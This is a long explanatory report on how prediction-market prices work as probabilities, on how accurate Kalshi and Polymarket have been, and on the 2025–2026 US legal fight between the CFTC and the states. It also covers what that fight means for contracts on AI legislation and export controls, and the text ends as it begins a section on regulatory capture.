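# Political influence over prediction markets and what it means for forecasting AI policy

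## How event contracts work and when a price is a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. These are usually called event contracts, and each pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract should be worth more when the event is more likely, so journalists, investors and officials read its price as a probability. They take a price of 40 cents on a $1 contract to mean the event has a 40% chance of happening, which traders call its implied probability.

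People have bet on elections for centuries. The modern form dates from 1988, when three University of Iowa professors opened a small market on the presidential election to test whether prices would forecast better than polls. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, the Iowa prices were more accurate than the polls three-fourths of the time between 1988 and 2004. Two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, now dominate prediction markets. Both have hired politically connected advisers and taken money from investors close to the president, while a federal agency fights the states over who may regulate them. The companies list contracts on AI legislation, chip export controls and events at AI companies. How far anyone should rely on those prices depends partly on how they form and who has a stake in the result.

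### One contract, from listing to payout

Suppose an exchange wants to offer Americans a contract on whether Congress will enact a law overriding state AI laws before 1 July 2027. It needs a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, which makes it a designated contract market. Exchanges usually list contracts by self-certification, which means they tell the CFTC that a contract complies with the law and don't wait for approval. The agency can still open a 90-day review and block a contract that involves, say, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. North, Morris and colleagues (2026) report in a law-firm memo, *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*, that exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025. One listing can cover many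 individual contracts, such as one for every match in a season.

Trades go through an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest bid (the most any buyer offers) is 38 cents and the lowest ask (the least any seller will take) is 42 cents. The 4-cent gap is the spread, and a website would probably show the midpoint, 40 cents, or the price of the last trade. Market makers are traders who post both bids and asks and make their money from the spread. Without them, a contract with little trading may have no serious offers on one side for hours.

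Someone who expects the bill to fail can buy No without first owning a Yes contract. If one person bids 40 cents for Yes and another bids 60 cents for No, the platform takes their combined dollar and creates one contract of each kind. It holds the dollar until settlement, so neither side can lose more than it paid and the winner doesn't have to rely on the loser to pay. If the president signs the bill in May, the Yes holder collects $1, a profit of 60 cents before fees. If the bill has not become law by July, the No holder collects the dollar and makes 40 cents. Either of them can sell earlier at the price then available in the order book.

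The book also shows how much money it would take to move the price from 40 cents. Say sellers offer 300 Yes contracts at 42 cents and 400 at 45 cents, and the next offer is at 50 cents. Buying all 700 would cost $306 and raise the lowest ask to 50 cents. A market like this is thin. In a deeper one, $306 would hardly move the price.

### Why 40 cents reads as 40%, and when it should

A trader who gives the bill a 50% chance expects to make 10 cents on a Yes contract bought at 40 cents, since it pays a dollar half the time. Buying it pushes the Yes price up. A trader who gives the bill a 30% chance buys No at 60 cents, also expecting to make 10 cents, and pushes the Yes price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. If traders have researched the question, that price should be somewhere near the true chance.

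For a price to work as a probability, several conditions must hold. The market must have enough money in it and be open to new traders, or wrong prices will stay wrong. If a price is off by 5 cents and there is only $300 of offers behind it, the possible profit is too small to justify an afternoon reading committee reports. Traders must have no outside stake, meaning nothing to gain or lose from the event or its quoted price apart from the contract itself. The contract's wording must also settle the question readers think it covers. A law that overrode only some state AI laws would be a problem for the invented contract above. Time matters a little too, because if safe investments pay 4% a year and the platform pays no interest, a certain dollar a year away is worth about 96 cents today.

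Even if all of that holds, the economist Charles Manski argued, the price reveals less about traders' beliefs than most people assume. In the model in his *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), traders care only about expected profit, and each one stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At 40 cents, $100 buys 250 Yes contracts, while at 60 cents $100 buys about 167 No contracts. Yes and No contracts come in pairs, so the totals must match, and they match only when 40% of the money is on Yes. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a price of 40 cents therefore means that 40% of traders put the chance above 40%. It doesn't show how far above. If the buyers think 41% and the sellers think zero, the average belief is close to 16%. If the buyers are certain and the sellers think 39%, the average is near 64%. For a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere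 from p² to 2p − p².

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that hardly anyone bets like this. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), they gave traders logarithmic utility, a standard way to model an extra dollar mattering less to someone who already has many. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. At 40 cents, someone with $1,000 who believes 50% buys about 417 contracts, and someone with $1,000 who believes 30% sells about 417. Demand is proportional to the distance between belief and price, so the market balances exactly at the average belief. With other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly equals the average belief, but the gap was typically within one percentage point when beliefs spread over about ten points. The gap stayed small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and grew towards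 $0 and $1.

On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while about 62% of people polled thought Bush was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated what average estimate of Bush's chances would fit both numbers under a range of assumptions, and the result was near 55% every time.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to be right on the narrow point, since Manski's wide range needs traders who bet everything on a small edge. But their result rests on two assumptions that look doubtful in politics. The first is that wealth and belief are unrelated. If they are related, the price becomes an average of beliefs weighted by money. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of wallets (the accounts from which people trade) held 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket.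 Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by money may even make prices more accurate, if accurate traders grow rich. That is plausible for people who made their money by trading, but less so for people who were already rich.

The other assumption is that nobody trades to hedge a stake outside the market, but some traders already do. In April 2026, according to *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), an environmental hedge fund used a Kalshi contract tied to California's carbon allowance auction to cover its risk.

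The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered Manski more bluntly in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004). It objected that nobody had needed the price to equal the average belief, and that the price's defenders had claimed only that it predicts well. That claim has to be checked against records of past prices and outcomes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 30% of all events priced at 30% should happen. Suppose ten AI bills come before Congress and three become law. A forecaster who gave each bill 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are not much use because they don't distinguish the bills that passed from those that failed.

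The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecaster who said 30% throughout has a squared error of 0.49 on each of the three bills that passed and 0.09 on each of the seven that failed, which averages to 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% to five bills, three of which pass, and 0% to the other five, which all fail. This forecaster is calibrated too, but scores 0.12. Saying 50% for every event always scores 0.25. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest beliefs.

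Manski thought it might be better to use such rules and ask people directly, and Metaculus does roughly this. Its users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and it scores everyone once the answer is known. Some of its tournaments offer prizes, but nobody trades. Manifold is a market, but people trade in play money, and any user can write a question. Neither site gives people with secret information much financial reason to use it, and neither is useful for hedging. Because there is not much money at stake, well-informed outsiders also have less reason to correct mistakes, and pushing the displayed number costs almost nothing. Manski also stressed that asking people directly shows how widely their opinions differ, which a price cannot do.

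### Kalshi, Polymarket and the small corner for policy

Kalshi is a CFTC-licensed exchange. Polymarket runs two venues. The older and larger one, Polymarket International, is not regulated by the CFTC. It settles trades on a public blockchain in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and customers trade from wallets that carry no names. Americans can reach it with a VPN, which hides their location, and The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) puts US traders at about 30% of its volume in the year to April 2026. The second venue, Polymarket US, must follow the same rules as Kalshi. It had $1.3 billion of trading in April 2026, against $9 billion on the international venue, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). It is unclear how long the company can legally run both, according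 to AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan* (2026).

Pew puts the combined volume of Kalshi and the international Polymarket at about $24 billion for April 2026, up from less than $5 billion seven months earlier. The football World Cup helped push July's volume above $50 billion. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports a total of $19.46 billion for one week in late September, with 80.5% of it on Kalshi.

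Most of this trading is on sport. Pew found that sport made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and politics 4% between July 2024 and early May 2026. On Polymarket, sport made up 39% and politics 32%. Chernikova reports that by November 2026, sport and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's monthly volume, and finance and economics together less than 1%.

Most of the money in political contracts goes to elections, and most of that to presidential elections. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion on the 2026 races and $8.5 billion on those of 2024. Traders have already put $3.1 billion into 2028. Contracts on AI bills get only part of the rest. The median political contract on Kalshi had drawn just 127 trades by the end of 2025, according to the economist Nam Anh Le.

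Volume figures also overstate how much money is traded, because the usual method counts every contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. A contract bought for half a cent adds a full dollar. On Saturday 19 September 2026 Kalshi recorded about $3 billion of trading, and *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) traced 38% of it to long-shot parlays, bets that pay only if several results all come in. The stakes on those parlays came to $4.1 million. Open interest, the money in positions that have not yet settled, is a more conservative measure. According to The Block, it fell from around $2 billion to $1.2 billion during July, the record month.

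### How accurate the prices have been

Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. This is less impressive than it sounds because 74% of the platform's Yes/No markets have ended in No (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*), so always predicting No would be right about three times in four.

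Calibration is a harder test. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured it using 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each subject and length of time before closing, Le fitted a curve from prices to actual frequencies. A slope of 1 means that prices are neither too close to 50% nor too far from it, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close. Sports contracts had a slope near 1 in the last two days before closing. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before closing, so a price of 70 cents a week before closing corresponded to a chance of about 83%. By the same calculation, the 40-cent price on the invented AI bill corresponds to a chance of roughly 32%.

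I would be wrong to lean on that 32%, a careful reader might say, and the objection is fair.

Le's figure uses only the slope, the political category mixes elections with government policy, and by a conservative estimate about half of the variation between slopes is statistical noise. The direction of the error is better established, since it appears on both platforms. Racetrack studies found the same error long ago, with bettors overpaying for outsiders and underpaying for favourites, as *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) recounts. Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions now make a business of trading against this bias. Calibration is uneven even in sport, where *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found single-game prices on Kalshi well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so close to the end, and multi-game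 parlays consistently overpriced.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable verdict. It tests whether money on Polymarket flows to informative contracts or merely to famous ones. Of the 1,000 largest markets, 679 had usable data, and the paper compares each one's price seven days before settlement with the outcome. Contracts priced within 25 cents of the outcome held 68.2% of the volume, and their average error was 3 cents. Another 19 heavily traded contracts had prices far from the outcome and held 22.1% of the volume, most of it on the 2024 presidential election.

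Mancino and colleagues call the first group well calibrated, which stretches the term. A contract priced at 60 cents can never be within 25 cents of its outcome, however well judged the price, so the test favors prices near $0 or $1. The group's average error is also small partly because contracts were sorted into it for having small errors. The sample contains only the biggest markets, as Mancino and colleagues stress, so it is a poor guide to a thinly traded contract on a bill.

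Fan and colleagues' result is more useful for policy questions. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and sanctions, and dated each by its first news report. Among events with a contract trading one day before that report, only 56% had a main contract priced at 50 cents or more. For 51 central-bank rate decisions, which are scheduled in advance, the figure was 100%. A low price on an event that later happens is not necessarily a mistake, since three in ten events priced at 30 cents should happen, but the difference between scheduled and unscheduled events is large. Markets did better on sanctions and diplomatic measures, perhaps the events most similar to an export-control order, than on strikes. The median prices were 76 cents and 32 cents, though there were only 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures.

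Much of the difficulty in reading a price as a probability comes from the contract's deadline. A week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that day traded at 20 cents and the contract for a strike by 31 December traded at 75 cents. Traders expected a strike but doubted it would happen that soon, so the first price alone would have made a strike seem unlikely. Fan and colleagues treated each of 338 such sets of contracts as a single forecast and separated the information in prices about whether an event would happen from the information about when. Only about one eighth of the information was about when.

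Contracts on legislation usually have deadlines too, so their prices can be misread in the same way. The price of a contract on a law "before 1 July" depends on both the bill's prospects and the congressional calendar. If the platform also lists a later deadline, its price helps to separate the two. Combining deadlines can make a large difference. Fan and colleagues scored forecasts of whether an event would happen within seven days. The combined deadlines had a Brier score of 0.033, compared with 0.062 for the price of a single contract (lower is better). An event followed within seven days on only 3.9% of the days they scored, so forecasting 3.9% every time would have scored about 0.038, better than the single contract.

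## The US fight over who regulates event contracts

The contract on a law overriding state AI laws can have a useful price only if an exchange is allowed to list it and enough people are allowed to trade it. In the United States, both depend on whether an event contract is a derivative or a bet. The CFTC regulates derivatives nationwide, while each state regulates gambling within its borders. Nearly all the lawsuits concern sport, where most of the money is, but they depend on a few words in a federal statute that also determine who regulates a contract on chip export controls.

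### The Commodity Exchange Act, step by step

The statute is the Commodity Exchange Act, which grew out of a 1922 law on grain futures (agreements to buy or sell grain later at a price fixed now). In 1974 Congress extended it beyond farm goods, created the CFTC and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain derivatives. In 2000 Congress extended the act to events that have economic consequences and are beyond the traders' control. An AI company betting on its own release date would have trouble meeting the second condition, because it has control over that date.

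After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added swaps to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authority. In finance, a swap is usually an exchange of payments, such as when a company with a variable-rate loan pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the variable rate. Congress defined the term much more broadly. One of the definition's six parts covers any contract whose payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

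This definition matters because two other provisions give the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on a designated contract market and bar ordinary people from trading swaps anywhere else. Kalshi therefore argues that its event contracts are swaps traded on a licensed exchange, so only the CFTC may regulate them. If Kalshi is right, federal law would override conflicting state gambling law (federal preemption). If an event contract is not a swap, a state can treat it as an unlicensed bet despite Kalshi's federal licence.

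An exchange can self-certify a contract and open trading the next business day. It may ask the CFTC for approval instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, but it has little reason to.

The "special rule", also from 2010, lets the CFTC block contracts on public-interest grounds. It applies only to contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, an activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar.

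In 2011 the CFTC wrote Regulation 40.11, which carries out the special rule but is stricter than the statute. It bars exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a subject it names. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), from a law firm that advises on derivatives, notes that this is a blanket ban that requires no finding about the public interest. Yet the same regulation lets the agency review such contracts one at a time over 90 days. Whether the regulation was a ban or a power to review hardly mattered until January 2025, when Kalshi began listing sports contracts and the CFTC neither approved nor banned them. Kalshi treats the agency's inaction as permission, while Nevada, which has tried to stop the contracts, argues that the 2011 ban still applies.

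### From banning election contracts to defending them

The CFTC used to be the industry's main opponent. In 2022 it fined Polymarket $1.4 million for offering unregistered contracts and ordered it to stop offering them to Americans. Kalshi had won a licence in 2020, after a nine-month review. In 2023 the CFTC banned Kalshi's proposed contracts on which party would control Congress, treating them as gaming. Rostin Behnam, then the agency's chairman, argued that such contracts would make the CFTC an "election cop" that had to look for manipulation and false reports in political campaigns without a mandate from Congress.

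Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district court in Washington overturned the ban. The court found that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that represents Nevada in its case against Kalshi. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether betting on elections harms the public.

The CFTC appealed its loss to Kalshi. Kalshi told the appeals court that Congress had sport in mind when it used the word "gaming", and that "the classic example is a contract on the outcome of a sporting event", but a few months later it was selling such contracts.

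In May 2025, the CFTC dropped its appeal. It also dropped an investigation into whether Americans could still use Polymarket, according to White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*, an article in a newsletter on technology and finance. Polymarket then bought a CFTC-licensed exchange, and the agency issued a letter clearing the company to return to the United States. White links the agency's shift to the new administration, whose nominee for CFTC chair at the time sat on Kalshi's board.

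Dropping the appeal left the 2024 ruling in place but weak as a precedent. A district judge's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court has ruled on whether contracts on politics are gaming.

### Michael Selig's agenda

Michael Selig, who became chairman after that nomination failed, set out the new policy on 29 January 2026. He said that event contracts had existed under CFTC rules for more than two decades and that legal uncertainty was holding them back. He told the staff to withdraw the agency's earlier restrictions, start writing new rules and defend the CFTC's jurisdiction in court.

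On 4 February, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned gaming contracts outright and settled the definition of gaming, as Selig's predecessors had wanted. Selig called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that officials would judge whether a contract was worthwhile. The agency also withdrew a September 2025 staff letter that had told exchanges to prepare for losing lawsuits against the states, for instance by planning how to close out customers' positions.

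On 17 February the agency made its first court filing in the dispute. It argued to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that event contracts are swaps and that states cannot apply their gambling laws to them on a licensed exchange. The same day, the court refused to stop Nevada from acting against Kalshi while an appeal was pending, and Nevada sued Kalshi in state court, as Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* (2026) reported.

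In March the CFTC issued an advance notice, which agencies use to ask questions before proposing a rule. It asked the public about 40 questions, on subjects including settlement, manipulation and the public interest, and received more than 3,500 comments. By late August the CFTC had licensed 12 new exchanges, known as designated contract markets, since the start of 2025 and had 14 applications waiting.

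The CFTC published the proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), on 12 June. It would replace the 2011 ban with a case-by-case test. A contract would fall under the special rule only if its settlement depends on an event within one of the listed activities. A contract on whether a terrorist attack occurs would involve terrorism, but a contract on the amount of oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz would not involve war, even though a war could affect the amount.

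Gaming would mean a rule-governed activity that people take part in for recreation or to entertain others, with measurable results that depend on the participants' luck, skill or athletic ability. A contract on a football player's touchdowns would count, but one on attendance at the same match would not, because attendance depends on decisions to buy tickets. Elections and awards would not count either. According to the law firm Katten, the agency did not define gaming as betting because that would have made every event contract gaming and left the special rule with no limit on its scope.

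For contracts that fall under the special rule, the CFTC would weigh whether the contract helps people hedge or produces useful information, and how easy it would be to manipulate or to trade on inside information. No single factor would be decisive. The agency would have to open a review within ten days of listing. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the 90-day review, but the exchange could refuse.

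The proposal would help the platforms considerably. It would remove the strongest regulatory argument against sports contracts, let trading continue throughout a review, and exempt most political contracts from the public-interest test. Comments closed on 27 July, and the proposal was still pending in late August. The law firm Cahill notes that the proposal has no legal effect unless the CFTC publishes a final rule, which would take effect 60 days after publication.

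On 2 April, Selig's CFTC and the Department of Justice sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois, which had tried to apply their gambling laws to prediction markets. Suits against New York and Wisconsin followed on 24 and 28 April. By 23 June the CFTC had also sued, or sought to join suits against, Michigan, Minnesota, Rhode Island, New Mexico and Kentucky, for a total of ten states on K&L Gates' list.

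In July a Michigan state court ordered Kalshi to cancel certain trades that it had already executed for Michigan residents. The CFTC responded on 14 July by using its emergency powers to order Kalshi to honour them, but Kalshi had reportedly complied with the court by then. Conflicts like this harm the people whose trades are cancelled. They also make prices less accurate, because a trader who thinks a court may cancel a winning position has less reason to spend money correcting a wrong price.

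### Gambling or a national derivatives market

The states' argument begins with their long history of deciding what gambling to allow, from Nevada's casinos to outright prohibition. States that allow sports betting license the companies, tax them and impose rules to protect customers. Massachusetts, for instance, sets a minimum age of 21 for sports betting, whereas Kalshi accepts customers at 18. Some states require betting companies to watch for signs of addiction, such as a run of rapid deposits, and to notify the customer or impose a break. Kalshi lets customers exclude themselves but had no automated safeguards of that kind when White wrote in 2025.

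Kalshi's advertising has helped the states' case. It has called itself "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", and sports brought in 95% of its revenue in 2025. A customer who takes the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points makes much the same bet on Kalshi as at a casino's sportsbook. Kalshi answers that its customers trade with one another, whereas a casino takes the other side of every bet and profits when customers lose. That is a real difference but a weak legal argument, since poker players also bet against each other while the room takes a cut, and states regulate poker rooms as gambling.

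The states and their licensed companies also have money at stake. Sportsbooks such as FanDuel and DraftKings pay billions of dollars in state taxes and regard the prediction markets as rivals that are cutting corners, according to Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Native American tribes, which run casinos under agreements with the states, have sued platforms in California, New Mexico and Wisconsin. These financial interests don't make the argument wrong, but they explain why the coalition is so broad, with Republican and Democratic attorneys general signing the same briefs.

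The argument for federal regulation is that a derivatives market cannot work if each state writes its own rules. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 partly to end a patchwork of state regulation, and a Kalshi spokeswoman has made the same argument against having 50 different regulators. Splitting the market by state would also stop traders in different states from betting against each other, and markets with fewer traders are usually less liquid.

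The states reply that betting companies already use geofencing, software that blocks customers by location, so Kalshi could keep sports contracts out of Nevada and still offer them elsewhere. That answers the practical objection for sports contracts, but it is less persuasive for a contract on an act of Congress, which would affect businesses in every state. There is no obvious reason why a Nevadan and a Californian hedging against the same law should face different rules.

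The CFTC's ability to replace the states in protecting customers is more doubtful. Its mandate centres on fraud, manipulation and market integrity, and it designed its rules for businesses that hedge wheat or oil. Laurian Cristea, a lawyer who specialises in CFTC exchanges, told White that the agency's budget hardly grew even when Congress gave it the very large swaps market to regulate.

### Two appeals courts, two answers

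On 6 April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, became the first federal appeals court to rule on the dispute. New Jersey had ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), the judges voted two to one to leave in place a court order that stopped the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi.

The majority reasoned that Kalshi's contracts were swaps because the result of a match can have financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and towns, which is all the definition requires. Since the contracts were swaps traded on a licensed exchange, the majority concluded that federal law overrode state gambling law. It defined the field that Congress had taken over as "trading on a DCM" (a designated contract market), not gambling as a whole. New Jersey had warned that the CFTC would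 end up regulating bingo and neighbourhood ping-pong. The majority found this far-fetched and noted that Congress had authorised the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to refine the definition of a swap.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed on 28 August in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), when three judges refused to protect Kalshi's sports contracts from Nevada regulation. They accepted that federal law overrides state law for swaps on a licensed exchange, so the case depended on whether sports contracts are swaps.

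They gave three reasons for thinking not. In ordinary English, they said, a match is an event, and a team's victory is the outcome of one. They read "associated with" as requiring an inherent connection between an event and economic consequences, because almost anything eventually has some financial effect. They also found it implausible that Congress would have given the CFTC national control of gambling in a Wall Street reform law without saying so clearly.

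The judges' most awkward question for Kalshi was about ordinary sportsbooks. If a bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi, it should also be a swap at Caesars Palace. But ordinary people may not trade swaps off a licensed exchange, so everyone who has bet at a casino since the 2010 law would have broken federal law. The judges also found the Third Circuit's answer about ping-pong unpersuasive, since Kalshi already lists table tennis.

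They also held that the 2011 regulation bans gaming contracts regardless of how a swap is defined, so Kalshi's sports contracts were unlawful even under CFTC rules. They cited Kalshi's own 2024 brief against it on this point. Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but was less sure about the statute, which seemed to him to leave the CFTC free to permit gaming contracts. Finalizing the June proposal would remove the regulatory ban but would not resolve the court's objection that sports contracts are probably not swaps.

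Each reading has a serious problem. The dissenting judge in the Third Circuit admitted that sports contracts fit the plain words of the definition, and the Ninth Circuit called Kalshi's reading "colorable", meaning legally plausible. But the plain reading would have turned a great many sports bettors into criminals without anyone noticing. The Ninth Circuit avoids that absurd result by distinguishing an event from its outcome, but the distinction is hard to apply. A bill's passage, for example, is both an event and the outcome of a vote.

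Neither ruling is final, as Katten stresses. Both concern temporary orders, and the courts applied different standards. The Third Circuit required Kalshi to show only a "reasonable" chance of winning, which can be below 50%, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether Kalshi was likely to win.

District judges are divided too. Judges in Tennessee, Arizona and Minnesota have blocked enforcement of state law, which in Minnesota was a ban specifically on prediction markets. Judges in Maryland, Ohio, Michigan, New York and Wisconsin have refused to block it. Appeals from Maryland, Ohio and Tennessee were pending in the Fourth and Sixth Circuits in early September, according to the law firm Freshfields.

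### The October rules and New Jersey's petition

The CFTC answered the sportsbook question on 9 October with a rule, effective on publication, that bets at licensed sportsbooks are not swaps. The same day, it proposed a second rule that would write event contracts into the definition of a swap. The proposal covers contracts on politics and culture as well as sport, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, reported that the agency had sent both rules to the White House in September, soon after the Ninth Circuit's decision.

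The two rules would give the same bet a different legal status depending on where a customer places it. This would remove the absurd result that troubled the Ninth Circuit, since sportsbook customers would no longer be trading illegal swaps, but it leaves unclear why Congress would have wanted the distinction. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the CFTC will presumably rely on the power Congress gave it, together with the Securities and Exchange Commission, to define swaps further. Judges may give a definition written under that power more weight than an agency's reading of the existing definition.

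New Jersey had already asked the Supreme Court, on 2 September, to decide whether Dodd-Frank stops states from regulating sports bets placed within their borders on CFTC-registered markets (Dorson, 2026, *New Jersey Files Petition For Supreme Court To Consider Prediction Case*). The case is *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026). In October, Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to take it, as did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*).

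Kalshi wants the Supreme Court to refuse New Jersey's petition, arguing that lower courts should consider the new CFTC rules first (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*). This is a fair procedural point, and delay also benefits Kalshi, which can keep offering sports contracts in New Jersey while the Third Circuit's ruling stands.

### The November warning to Kalshi

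The CFTC has been stricter about how platforms file contracts. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that in September the agency warned that contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event are especially easy to manipulate, and that platforms must address the risk before listing them. A contract on whether an AI executive will use a particular phrase at a hearing would be one such contract.

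In November Politico reported that the CFTC had privately told Kalshi to expect charges. The investigation concerns dozens of products that Kalshi allegedly offered without notifying the agency, according to Wilkins's *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (2026). Kalshi called the matter a "procedural error" over a handful of contracts, many of which had not gone live. EconoTimes' *CFTC Examines Whether Kalshi Properly Notified It of Proposed Contracts* (2026) reports that the company told CNBC the agency had flagged weather-related submissions.

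The allegation is about missing notices, and the CFTC has not objected to the contracts themselves, so Wilkins's suggestion that the case could be a major reversal after years of self-regulation seems too strong given what is known. The notices still matter because exchanges need no approval, and without a notice the regulator may not see a contract before people trade it. If Kalshi did skip them, the states would have good reason to doubt that the CFTC supervises these markets as closely as it tells the courts.

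### What each outcome would mean for contracts on AI policy

If the Supreme Court takes the case and agrees with the Third Circuit, states could not apply their gambling laws to contracts on AI policy, because a law overriding state AI laws or an order restricting chip exports clearly has economic consequences. Americans in every state could then trade these contracts on a licensed exchange, and the CFTC would be the only regulator able to block them.

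If the June proposal also became final, few contracts would face the CFTC's public-interest test. Legislation is not on the special rule's list, and an export order would probably fall outside the category of war for the same reason as oil shipments through Hormuz. The CFTC therefore could not apply the test to contracts on either, even though the test covers the risk of insider trading, which seems serious for an unannounced export order. It would have to rely on its other powers, such as enforcing exchanges' duty to prevent manipulation and the law on insider trading. The CFTC could still review contracts on the theft of an AI company's model or on a cyberattack, since they would involve a crime.

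If the Supreme Court followed the Ninth Circuit, the legal position of AI contracts would be less certain, but they could still be defended. The Ninth Circuit said that states may not regulate genuine swaps, and gave weather and interest-rate swaps as examples. An export order directly affects chipmakers' sales, so a contract on one looks much more like those swaps than like a bet on the Raiders. The enactment of an AI bill is also an event, not just the result of a game. A contract on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month would be harder to defend, because it depends on the outcome of a contest.

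Election contracts are the important test here. Nevada told Kalshi to stop offering them as well, and the Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the district court without deciding it. A judge who found that elections lack an inherent connection with economic consequences might say the same of some bills. State gambling law could then apply to contracts on those bills, and Nevada's covers bets on sporting events "or other events".

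Losing sports contracts would hurt AI contracts even if the AI contracts remained legal. Kalshi earned almost all its 2025 revenue from sport, so without it the company might have less to spend on attracting traders and market makers to its smaller contracts. Some sports customers presumably also trade political contracts occasionally. It is unclear how much money would leave, but contracts on AI bills already attract little.

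If the Supreme Court declines the case, the rules will keep varying by region until another case reaches it. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based and many of the people best informed about AI live. Blocking Californians only from sports contracts would have little effect on the prices of AI contracts. But if a platform found it simpler to leave the state, AI contracts would lose well-informed traders, including some of those most likely to hold inside information.

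The biggest threat to these contracts comes from Congress. The proposed Event Contract Enforcement Act would bar exchanges from listing contracts on the conduct of any branch of the federal government, or of state and local governments. The STOP Corrupt Bets Act would ban contracts on actions by the US government, as well as on sport, elections and military action. Either bill would remove contracts on AI legislation and export controls from licensed exchanges, while contracts on AI companies' products could mostly remain. K&L Gates counted at least 21 bills on prediction markets in this Congress, and none had left committee by late August.

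Wilkins expects prediction markets to be one of the Democrats' main targets when they take power in Congress in January. A ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so it looks unlikely in the next two years. If a ban on licensed exchanges did pass, it could leave Polymarket International, where traders use anonymous wallets, as the main source of prices on AI laws.

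## Advisers, investors and donations: is this regulatory capture?

The CFTC went from being the industry's main opponent to defending it while Kalshi and Polymarket were building ties to the president's family and to both parties. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has steered its regulator towards its own interests and away from the public's. If they are right, market prices on AI policy may be less reliable as probabilities, because the CFTC is supposed to catch people who manipulate those prices or trade on inside information.

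### The president's family

Kalshi announced on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, that it had hired Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, as a strategic adviser. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote in *Kalshi names Donald Trump Jr. as strategic advisor* that Trump Jr. would "open doors to new partnerships and audiences". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump Jr. praised the company for having "sued the Biden administration".

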